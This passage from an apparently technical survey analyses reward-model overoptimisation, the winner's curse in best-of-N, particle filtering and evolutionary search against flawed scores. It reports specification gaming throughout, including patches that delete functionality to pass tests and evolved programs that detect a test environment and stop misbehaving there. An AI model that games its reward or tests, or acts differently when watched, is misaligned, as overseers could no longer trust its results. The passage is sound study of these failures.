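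As a remedy, Jin and colleagues proposed evolution control, in which the true function re-scores some of the candidates during the search, but it has to do so often enough. In *Reducing Fitness Evaluations Using Clustering Techniques and Neural Network Ensembles*, Jin and Sendhoff found that the search on a 30-variable Ackley function could still reach a false minimum if the share re-scored was far below a third.

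### When no true evaluation is available

Evolution control requires a true function that the search can call. *Data-Driven Evolutionary Optimization* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an offline case in which the search cannot generate new data once it has started, so its only information about the true objective is the existing data set.

One example is a blast furnace, where the only data were noisy production records, which the engineers smoothed before fitting surrogates to them. Another is the design of a regional trauma system, where a plan's quality has to be computed from 40,000 emergency records. For a furnace that melts magnesia, the engineers had so little data that they fitted a simple polynomial and used it in place of the true objective to generate more. These synthetic points can stabilise a surrogate, but they contain no new measurements, so if the polynomial puts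 the best setting in the wrong place, they will repeat the error.

Jin and colleagues also warn that it is hard to validate an offline result before using it. The surrogate's own score can't validate the result, because the search optimized for that score.

### How far a frozen reward model fits the offline case

Search against a frozen reward model meets the main conditions of the offline case. The raters' comparisons and the model's training are finished before the search begins, so the model's error on every possible answer is fixed. The search receives no true values for the answers it finds, and it moves towards high scores whether or not the training data contain similar answers. The 12-variable networks misled the evolution strategy under the same conditions, so we should expect a frozen reward model to have false optima too.

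The offline condition fits less closely in practice because a developer can often stop a search and pay people to rate the current best answers. The final result can also be easy to check. A person can read a short explanation in a minute, whereas a furnace setting has to be tested in a furnace. Checking is harder for a long program or a difficult proof, where a reader may miss the fault that produced the high score.

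The data differ more fundamentally. The networks in the Ackley experiments learned from exact values of the true function. A reward model trained on preferences learns from choices, and nobody has measured the true value of any answer in the data. Let h(x) be the score that would predict the raters' choices perfectly. With all three quantities on the same scale, the reward model's error splits into two parts:

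S(x) − U(x) = [S(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − U(x)].

The first bracket is the ordinary error of a surrogate, and more comparisons should shrink it. The second is the difference between what raters choose and what the designer wants. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training on more of their comparisons will make the model reproduce that preference more accurately.

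Preference scores also measure how much raters agree that an answer is better, which is different from how much better it is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that wins a share p of comparisons with a rival scores ln(p/(1 − p)) points more than that rival. Suppose a friendlier opening wins 99% of the time because everyone notices it, which makes it worth 4.6 points. Suppose correcting a subtle error wins only 70% of the time because many raters overlook the error, which makes the correction worth 0.85 points. If the gains add up, a friendly answer with the error outscores a plain answer without it by almost 4 points. This happens even when the reward model has learned the raters' choices perfectly.

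Surrogates for human judgement are older than language models. Jin mentions evolutionary design of art and music, where a person has to score every candidate and soon gets tired, so researchers fit a model to the person's opinions. Jin cites two such systems, and the survey lists both among those that assumed the surrogate was accurate and never went back to the original judge during the search. These systems are probably a closer precedent for reward models than surrogates for turbine blade design are.

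Text also has no agreed measure of distance, unlike the search space in the Ackley experiments, where anyone could see which regions lacked data. A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so it can score an answer sensibly even if no answer in its training data used similar words. That should make it more reliable far from its data than a network with 20 hidden nodes. But it can also fail very close to its data. Changing a plus to a minus in one line of a derivation barely alters the text but makes the conclusion false. If the reward model doesn't detect the change, it gives both versions nearly the same score. False optima in text can therefore occur close to training examples as well as in the gaps between them.

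Whether an answer is a peak also depends on the available moves, as it did for the trap. For text, a false optimum is an answer whose score no available rewrite can improve, although some of those rewrites would improve its true value.

The generator also matters. An evolution strategy mutates with random numbers, so it tries absurd designs as readily as sensible ones. A language model mostly writes plausible text, which keeps a search away from much of the nonsense that a reward model might overrate. How much this helps depends on how the search uses the model. Suppose an exploit, meaning a candidate that wins by reward hacking, needs three features, each of which appears independently in 1 answer out of 100. About one answer in a million has all three, so best-of-300 finds one in 0.03% of runs. But if each feature raises the score and rewrites keep the features their parent already has,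 three rounds of 100 rewrites, each round starting from the best answer so far, find all three in about half of runs.

Plausibility also does little to filter out the errors that matter most. A generator and a reward model built from similar pretrained models may share misconceptions. If they do, the generator will often make mistakes that the reward model fails to detect. The surrogate experiments therefore give us good reason to expect false optima in reward models, but we can't reliably use them to estimate how many samples it takes to reach one.

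### Exploits of hand-written scores

Scores that people write by hand can be wrong too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolutionary searches surprised them. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He wanted them to walk or crawl, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that reached a high speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

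Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that brakes aircraft as they land, and scored them partly by how little force they put on the aircraft. Some soon achieved perfect scores, though they would have had the worst possible result on a real runway. They applied a force so large that the simulator could not represent the number and recorded it as zero.

Charles Ofria was evolving small programs that copied themselves, and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. The system ran each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied too quickly. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying in response. They then copied quickly in the main environment.

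Researchers contributed these stories because they were striking, so we can't tell from the collection how often such things happen. For automated program repair, we have counts. Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and colleagues developed GenProg, which evolves patches for faulty programs. Each candidate is a list of edits that delete, insert or replace statements, using code from elsewhere in the same program. Its fitness is a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes, some of which show the fault while others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 real bugs, at about $8 each.

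In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches, first checking whether the patched programs gave the right output on the tests. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches did. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error, not what it output. The other 18 bugs each had at least one patch that passed the tests, but only 2 of them had a correct patch.

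Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single change that deletes functionality. Deletion is an easy way to satisfy a test suite. If a feature crashes on one input, deleting the feature stops the crash, and the other tests still pass unless they use it. Some of the deletions removed behaviour that users needed or opened security holes.

To see how much the evolutionary search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which does little except delete functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, and correct ones for 3, so it did at least as well as GenProg on both counts without any evolution. GenProg made few correct repairs partly because its edits may not have been able to express the right patch for many of the bugs, but wrong patches counted as repairs because of the scores.

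### Deceptive path, approximation error or loophole

Suppose a search stops at candidate x, and someone knows a better candidate b. The next step is to score b. If b scores higher than x, the score ranks the two correctly and the search failed to reach b. The path to b may be deceptive, the search may have been too short, or its moves may never produce b.

If b scores no higher than x, the score is at fault, and the next step is to compare the two using whatever the score was meant to approximate, such as a measurement, the raters' opinions or a test suite. If b is better by that standard, the fault is approximation error. If x is better or the two tie, the specification has a loophole.

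The coin problem can produce all three. With the original 20 tests, the correct program outscores the greedy one, so a search that stays at the greedy program is held there by a deceptive path or another of the obstacles to search. If a reward model instead reads the code without running it and gives the greedy program 0.9 and the correct one 0.8, the problem is approximation error, because running the 20 tests would reverse that order. If the tests cover only the amounts 1 to 5, both programs pass every test and tie, which is a loophole. Evolution control can't close it, because rerunning the same five tests gives the same tie, so someone has to add a test for the amount 6.

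Whether a fault is a loophole or an approximation error doesn't depend on whether the score was trained. Sims's creatures exploited a loophole, since they really did have a high average speed. Feldt's simulator was ordinary code, but its fault was approximation error, because a measurement on a real aircraft would have ranked the controllers correctly. The GenProg results contain both faults. For 37 bugs, the scripts failed to reproduce the test suite's verdict, and for 16, the test suite itself accepted a wrong patch. A reward model can also have both faults, one for each bracket in the formula above.

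To run the check on a reward model, someone writes one good answer by hand, and several raters compare it with the search's answer without seeing the scores. If the raters prefer the handwritten answer but the reward model doesn't score it higher, training the model on more comparisons between answers like these should help. If the raters prefer the search's answer and the designer still considers it worse, retraining on their choices would make the fault worse. The designer then has to ask the raters a different question, or give them the time and tools to notice what is wrong.

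## Choosing the best of many samples

If a reward model has false optima, we need to know how much search it takes to reach one. Best-of-N is the simplest case because it selects only once. No answer inherits an error from an earlier one, so the selection pressure depends only on N, the number of samples.

### The winner's curse

Suppose each answer's true value U and the error E in its score are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The score S = U + E then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages √2 times that, or about 3.55.

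U and E have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected true value is therefore 1.77, half its expected score. The best answer in the pool has an average true value of 2.51, but the program usually returns a different one. The winner's tendency to score above its true value is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

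*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for independent normal errors. If the true value U and the error E both average zero, an answer with score s has an expected true value of s · Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(E)). If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the winner's expected true value would be only a quarter of its score.

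| N | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As N grows, the score increasingly overstates the winner's quality, but the quality itself keeps rising. So a large gap between the winner's score and its measured quality doesn't show that a smaller N would have done better. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently from those in this example.

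### Why only the top scores matter

Rank all the answers that a model might write to a prompt by their scores, and let u be the share that score lower than a given answer. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at rank u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on an identity for V(N), the expected true value of the answer that best-of-N returns:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

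An answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's possible answers beats the other N − 1 samples with probability u^(N−1). With N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile wins 37% of the time, while a median answer practically never does. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores in 63% of runs and from the top 5% in more than 99%. Best-of-N therefore depends on the quality of answers in roughly the top 1/N of scores, and hardly at all on how well the reward model ranks the rest.

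Suppose an answer at rank u is correct with probability u, except that the top 0.1% are all exploits with a true value of zero. One sample is correct 50% of the time. Choosing the top-ranked of N samples raises accuracy to 94% at N = 31, but accuracy then falls to 89% at N = 100, 37% at N = 1,000 and less than 1% at N = 5,000. A test on 200 random answers would include no exploits about four times out of five. Benchmarks for reward models mostly report averages, which such a defect barely changes.

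The identity depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them has no effect. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) can't change direction more times than Q does. If Q never falls, more samples never make the result worse on average.

### Four kinds of error

The effect of a very large N depends on how common extreme scoring errors are. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct (U = 1) and half are wrong (U = 0). To score 5, a correct answer needs an error of 4 and a wrong one needs an error of 5. The chance that an answer scoring 5 is correct therefore depends on how much more common errors of 4 are than errors of 5. The table gives the chance that an answer is correct for three scores and four kinds of error.

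| Error in the score | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 20 | Best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Gaussian), standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | Reaches a plateau |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% | Rises, then returns to the 50% average |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 on correct answers and 2 on wrong ones | 67% | 1.5% | Nearly 0% | Ends below random choice |

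If errors are normally distributed, an error of 4 is 90 times as common as an error of 5, and the ratio keeps growing for larger errors, so an extreme score is strong evidence of a correct answer. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor, about 2.7, with every extra point, so beyond a certain score a higher one adds no further evidence.

Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Errors of 19 and 20 are almost equally common, so a score of 20 is very weak evidence of whether the answer is correct. Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy in this example peaks at N = 11. In the last row, most extreme scores come from wrong answers simply because wrong answers' scores vary more.

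Gui and colleagues prove that these four outcomes hold in general when true values have an upper and lower limit. They also show that a better reward model may only delay the decline in quality. In a simulation with heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from N = 12 to N = 32. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors mixed into normal ones eventually brings quality back to the average. In another simulation, with normal errors that were largest on bad answers, the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality still peaked at N = 32 and had dropped by 0.6 standard deviations by N = 512.

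Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Average scores decide the contest when N is small, and the spread of the scores decides it when N is large. If both groups have normal scores, and the correct answers score higher on average but the wrong ones vary more, the wrong side catches up at roughly

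n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. A modest mistake in estimating the spread can therefore change the predicted turning point several hundredfold.

### Verifiers that only accept or reject

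A yes-or-no verifier gives every accepted answer the same score, so Q is flat at the top and accuracy on a given question reaches a ceiling. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are correct.

More samples raise the chance of finding an accepted answer, but they can't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. With 20 samples, at least one passes in 96% of runs, so further sampling gains very little. If p is the share of correct samples and f the false-positive rate, the ceiling is

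p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the ceiling from 69% to 92%. On a harder question, where only 1% of samples are correct, the ceiling with a 5% false-positive rate is 17%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured such ceilings for the coding models of that time. It used the original unit tests from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks as the verifier, and much larger test sets to decide which programs were really correct. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the original tests. As a result, several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

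The study also scored the results, giving 1 point for a correct program, subtracting a set number of points for an accepted wrong one, and giving 0 when no program was accepted. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models tested. Easy tasks need only a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. The total score can therefore fall as attempts increase, even though the ceiling on each task doesn't change. These models are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any verifier with false positives.

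### Large reward models in place of human raters

Measuring how the true quality of the selected answer changes as the number of samples, n, grows very large would take too many human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. A proxy then selected the best of n answers, and the gold model's score for that answer counted as its true quality.

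As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. The curve fitted the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The quantity under the root is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers from the model's own. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly, from 1.9 at n = 100 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000, best-of-n can take a great many samples to move well past the peak.

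Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors it would keep rising with the proxy score. Some errors must have had heavier tails or depended on the quality of the answer.

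All the models in that work were from the GPT-3 generation. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

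This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M). Multiplying the data by 500 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so returns diminish quickly. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets, and one using log M explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to settle the form of the law, although the square root fit the larger proxies better. The pattern also held when noise in the gold model's choices reversed about a third of the labels.

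Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simplified model in which true values are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. The gain over a random answer can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the term with M in it, more selection can't raise this limit. For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so the largest useful N grows roughly in proportion to the amount of preference data.

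In both experiments, the gold model is the rater and also defines true quality, so what the rater chooses can't differ from what the designer wants. The experiments therefore measure only the approximation error, S(x) − h(x). With human raters, whose choices can differ from what the designer wants, quality by the designer's standard could peak earlier than these curves suggest.

### What the theorems prove

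Two theoretical papers from 2025 seem to show that quality must eventually fall as N grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold, even when the reward model's average squared error is small. As with surrogates, a small average error can hide a few badly overrated answers. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward model gives full marks to one worthless answer in every 100, this adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. Best-of-10 would include such an answer in about 10% of runs, and best-of-100 in about 63%.

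Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that only samples answers and reads their scores and probabilities. Suppose the ideal is to always give one particular answer, the model writes that answer 1% of the time, and the average squared error is again 0.01. Any such method will, in some case, fall short of the ideal by at least 0.25. Part of the loss therefore comes from the reward model and the generator, and no selection rule can remove it. They propose InferenceTimePessimism, a more cautious rule whose quality doesn't degrade as N grows.

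As N increased in experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell for several models, all scored by the same reward model.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) has a main theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Under this theorem, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily. Only a rise followed by a fall is the familiar pattern of reward hacking, and the paper's HedgeTune method looks for the peak of that curve.

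The accuracy curve is guaranteed to turn at most once if Q does, a condition missing from the theorem. The earlier example with exploits in the top 0.1% meets this condition. But suppose the bottom half of answers by score are wrong, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are right, and those above are wrong except for the top 1 in 100,000. Accuracy is then 49% for a single sample, 90% for best-of-10, 1% for best-of-1,000 and almost 100% for best-of-1,000,000. Both Q and the accuracy curve turn twice.

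### How often quality falls in practice

Gui and colleagues looked for such falls in a public data set with 32 answers to each prompt. Four models from 2024 wrote the answers, which cover mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Thirteen reward models scored them, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model.

In 59 pairings, the four top-scoring answers were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the programming task, MBPP+. With a reward model called Eurus-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three other reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, accuracy fell from the start and ended 7.6 to 17.1 points below the accuracy of a single sample.

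The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, and more of them were valid Python and included a description of what the function does. These are correlations, so they don't show which features raised the scores. How well a reward model chose also depended on which model had written the programs. The programs Eurus-7B scored highest were better than average among Llama 3 8B's programs but worse than average among Claude 3 Haiku's.

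A separate test used 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks, scored by four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the eight curves of accuracy against N had a statistically clear fall. When they were given only the answer, one curve did. Accuracy with Tulu-3 8B peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The change of format may have caused this fall, because no clear fall occurred when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format.

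These results are compatible with the theorems. Huang and colleagues prove that harmful reward models exist for a given average error, but not that they are typical, and Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows a curve that only rises. The pools are also small, with 32 answers per prompt, so best-of-N depends mostly on the top few percent of scores and a defect in the top 0.1% would barely show. Gui and colleagues prove that a curve measured up to some N cannot rule out a fall at larger N.

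Accuracy does fall outside programming when the pools are larger. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly in mathematics, and scored them with six highly ranked reward models. Some accuracy curves on mathematics problems rose and then fell. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition under which the formula for n* predicts a fall. Some of the answers came from weak generators such as Pythia-12B, so we can't infer from these results how often current models would have the same problem.

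### Capping N with labelled answers

A developer who has some answers labelled correct or incorrect can check whether the top-scoring answers are less accurate than average before choosing N. Gui and colleagues split each task's prompts into two halves and made this check on one half, using the four top-scoring answers. If those four were less accurate than average, they capped N at whichever value up to 32 had worked best on that half. Otherwise, they left N at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

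Compared with always using N = 32, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six bad pairings and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. A softer rule, which draws one of the 32 answers at random with better odds for higher ranks, gained nearly as much. Ordinary pairwise ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the top-four test did, so on these data a developer could have found most of those cases with a standard metric. The advantage of the top-four test is that it measures the part of the ranking that determines the result at a given N, but its findings may not hold above N = 32.

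Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal curves to the scores so far, treats the higher-scoring group as the correct answers, and uses n* to decide when to stop. In their experiments, it improved accuracy on problems where best-of-N accuracy fell, and used fewer samples. However, if exploits form the higher-scoring group, the rule will treat them as correct.

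### A robot with a faulty simulator

The same problem can arise when the verifier is a physics simulator. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on 60 household tasks with safety rules, such as keeping away from a person's hand. At each decision, a model proposed N short sequences of movements. The verifier simulated each sequence and chose the one with the best combined score for progress and safety. The researchers introduced known errors into the verifier by misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres in each direction, or by making its simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

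Across all tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of runs that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty verifiers, and to 49.8% with an exact one. Violations of the safety rules fell from 10.3% of runs to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the exact one. Selection still helped on average, but the verifiers' errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the gain in safety.

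Results did get worse on some tasks. On the hardest tasks involving people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the verifier's simulation, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked these tasks because the effect was strong there, and each figure comes from 50 runs, so the results show that a reversal can happen but not how often. The robot also makes up to 40 such choices in a run, so mistakes have more chances to add up than when best-of-N returns a single answer.

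Khattar and colleagues found clearer evidence of the cause by checking individual decisions. They took saved decisions with 75 candidates each and had the verifier choose from only the first N, excluding every movement it predicted to be unsafe. The chosen movement still broke a safety rule in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. The extra candidates included more movements that the verifier wrongly rated as both safe and effective, and a filter based on its own safety predictions can't remove them.

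## Premature convergence under repeated selection

Best-of-N needs a large N to reach the extreme scores where a reward model is least reliable. A search that selects repeatedly can reach those scores with a small population and mild selection, because the winners of each round become the parents of the next. This process also reduces the population's diversity, and does so just as quickly when the reward model has overrated the winner.

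### Takeover time

Takeover time is the number of generations that selection alone needs to fill a population with copies of its best member. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) derives it for the common selection methods. In tournament selection, a child differs from the best member only if every entrant in its tournament does. So if a share Q of the population differs from the best member, that share becomes Q^s in the next generation, where s is the tournament size.

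In a population of 100 with tournaments of two, Q starts at 0.99 and each generation squares it. The expected number of copies of the top scorer runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 28, 47, 72, 92, 99, so takeover needs nine generations. For a population of n, the time is roughly

t = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

With tournaments of ten, the population converges in three generations. Enlarging the population delays convergence surprisingly little. With tournaments of two, even a population of a million converges in only 24 generations.

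The formula doesn't include the true objective, so a sound program and an exploit both need nine generations to take over, as long as each has the top score. The size of the lead also makes no difference in a tournament. If parents are instead chosen in proportion to their scores, a candidate that scores ten times as much as the rest takes over in 4 generations, while one that scores 1% more needs over 900. Proportional selection therefore leaves plenty of time to notice small errors in the score, but almost no time to notice large ones.

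Takeover time also depends on which candidates are replaced. Some searches add one child at a time and delete the worst member to make room. By Goldberg and Deb's formula, this can cut the takeover time for 100 candidates to 2.3 generations, counting 100 births as one generation. They argue that the resulting premature convergence is one reason such a search needs a large population or several separate ones.

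These figures leave out crossover and mutation, which keep creating new candidates. Goldberg and Deb treat takeover time as a rough guide to how long a search can run before mutation becomes its main way of exploring. Mutation may add little exploration when a language model does it, since Gurkan and colleagues found that repeated rewriting keeps returning to the same program structures.

### Genetic drift

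Selection also loses candidates by chance. If children replace their parents and selection uses tournaments of two, the best of 100 candidates enters no tournament in 13% of runs and is lost after one generation. In the other runs it can still be lost in later generations while it has only a few copies, which brings the total chance of losing it to about 20%. Always carrying the best candidate over to the next generation removes this risk.

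Candidates with equal scores have no such protection. Drawing 100 parents at random, regardless of score, leaves 37% of the population without a child. Tournaments of two raise this to 43%, and tournaments of ten to 73%. *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* credits Blickle and Thiele with proposing this loss of diversity as a measure of selection pressure.

Genetic drift is the loss of diversity due to chance. Suppose half of a population solves a problem by algebra and half by geometry, and the two methods score the same. One method will still die out, after about 140 generations on average in a population of 100.

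Drift does more damage to features that matter a little. Goldberg and Deb point out that features with the largest effect on the score settle first, and minor ones settle along with them by accident. A program that wins because it is fast may lack a check for empty input that half of its rivals had. Its descendants then lack the check too, until mutation restores it. The wait is reasonable for a single small feature, but it grows exponentially with the number of changes that must happen together.

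### How selection compounds

Selection intensity measures how far one round of selection raises the average score, in standard deviations of the population's scores. If the scores are normally distributed, it is 0.56 for tournaments of two, 1.54 for tournaments of ten, and 1.40 for keeping the top fifth.

Suppose a search keeps the top fifth of a very large population and refills it with children that inherit their parents' scores exactly. After one round the survivors are the best 1 in 5 of the original candidates, after two rounds the best 1 in 25, and after five rounds the best 1 in 3,125. Each round selects no more strongly than best-of-5, but in the earlier example where exploits made up the top 0.1% of scores, only exploits would remain after five rounds.

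Suppose each round of selection keeps the best 20 candidates in a population of 100 and makes five exact copies of each. The second round then keeps only copies of the original best four, and the third keeps only copies of the best one. All the candidates are now identical, so further selection has no effect, and the result is the same as best-of-100.

Rewriting supplies new variety, so selection can also reach scores much rarer than 1 in 3,000. Suppose rewrites raise or lower the score at random, by just enough to restore the original spread. Each round then adds another 1.40 standard deviations. Five rounds add 7.0, a score that only about 1 in 800 billion of the original samples would reach. If children keep only half of each round's gain, the total is 3.5, or about 1 in 4,300. If they keep a fifth, it is 1.4, or about 1 in 12.

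The figure of 1 in 3,000 is therefore an illustration, and the real depth depends on how much of a parent's score carries over to its rewrites. True value and error may also carry over at different rates. A rewrite can easily break a delicate proof while keeping its confident tone. Suppose value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, but children keep 20% of their parents' advantage in value and 80% of their advantage in error. After five rounds of keeping the top fifth, average value has risen by 1.0 standard deviation and average error by 4.0. In best-of-N with the same scores, each would account for half of the winner's lead.

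### Selection among partial answers

Inheritance is unusually strict in particle filtering, which resamples partial answers (particles) after every step. Each copy keeps every step written so far, and later steps can't change them. Once all the particles share the same first step, the search can't recover a different one, because it has no mutation to alter earlier steps.

Drift alone can cause premature convergence. With 32 particles and identical scores, repeated random draws mean that all particles share an ancestor about 60 steps back, on average. A long competition problem can take more steps than that. A partial remedy in genetic algorithms is to spin a roulette wheel once, with equally spaced markers around it, instead of spinning it separately for every parent. The equivalent in particle filters is systematic resampling. If all scores are equal, either method copies each candidate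 exactly once, so none disappears by chance.

Even so, particle filtering does well on benchmarks. Puri and colleagues tested small models from 2024 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a budget of 64 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model | One answer | Best-of-N | Independent beam searches | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
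| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering's lead over best-of-N shrinks as the model gets stronger. To check whether the lead came from a few problems, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, ran each method 100 times on every MATH500 problem, with 32 samples per run. Particle filtering was more accurate on most problems.

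Golowich and colleagues also prove when the method works. The aim in their theory is to draw finished answers with the right frequencies, meaning the model's own probabilities reweighted by the true reward. The error is at most

√(H² · C · (D + 1) / N),

where H is the number of steps, N the number of particles, C the largest factor by which the ideal next-step probabilities exceed the model's, and D a measure of how far the process reward model's scores distort the distribution of partial answers. Doubling the length of the answer therefore calls for four times as many particles to keep the same guarantee.

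On problems built to test the theory, C and a stand-in for D predicted the sampling error well. On real mathematics problems they did not predict accuracy, which was often higher when the distortion was larger. One possible reason is that a benchmark accepts any correct solution, so a verifier that pushes every particle towards one correct method causes a large sampling error but still solves the problem.

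### Overconfident early scores

The first few steps of a solution rarely show whether it will succeed, so scores at that stage should be close together. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, compared a process reward model's scores for partial solutions, or particles, with the share of continuations that turned out correct. The scores were consistently too high. They also differed enough between particles for a few to take most of the places in the next round.

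The effective sample size measures this loss. It is 1/Σw², where w is each particle's chance of being drawn. If all 32 particles have equal chances, the effective sample size is 32. If one particle has half of the total and the others share the rest equally, it is 3.9.

Giannone and colleagues' remedy, Entropic Particle Filtering, watches this number during the first half of the answer. When it falls to half the number of particles or below, the method divides the scores by a temperature before resampling:

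temperature = (N / effective sample size) · (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the total number. Suppose a quarter of the steps are done and the effective sample size is 8 out of 32. The temperature is then 4 × 0.75 = 3, and a particle that was nine times as likely to be drawn as another becomes only about twice as likely. (Scores between 0 and 1 placed directly in the exponential could never trigger the rule, because the effective sample size would stay above 78% of N. The scores presumably enter on a wider scale, such as log-odds.)

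An optional addition, Look-ahead Modulation, has the model write one more step for each particle, scores it, and multiplies the particle's weight by that score. The search then discards the extra step.

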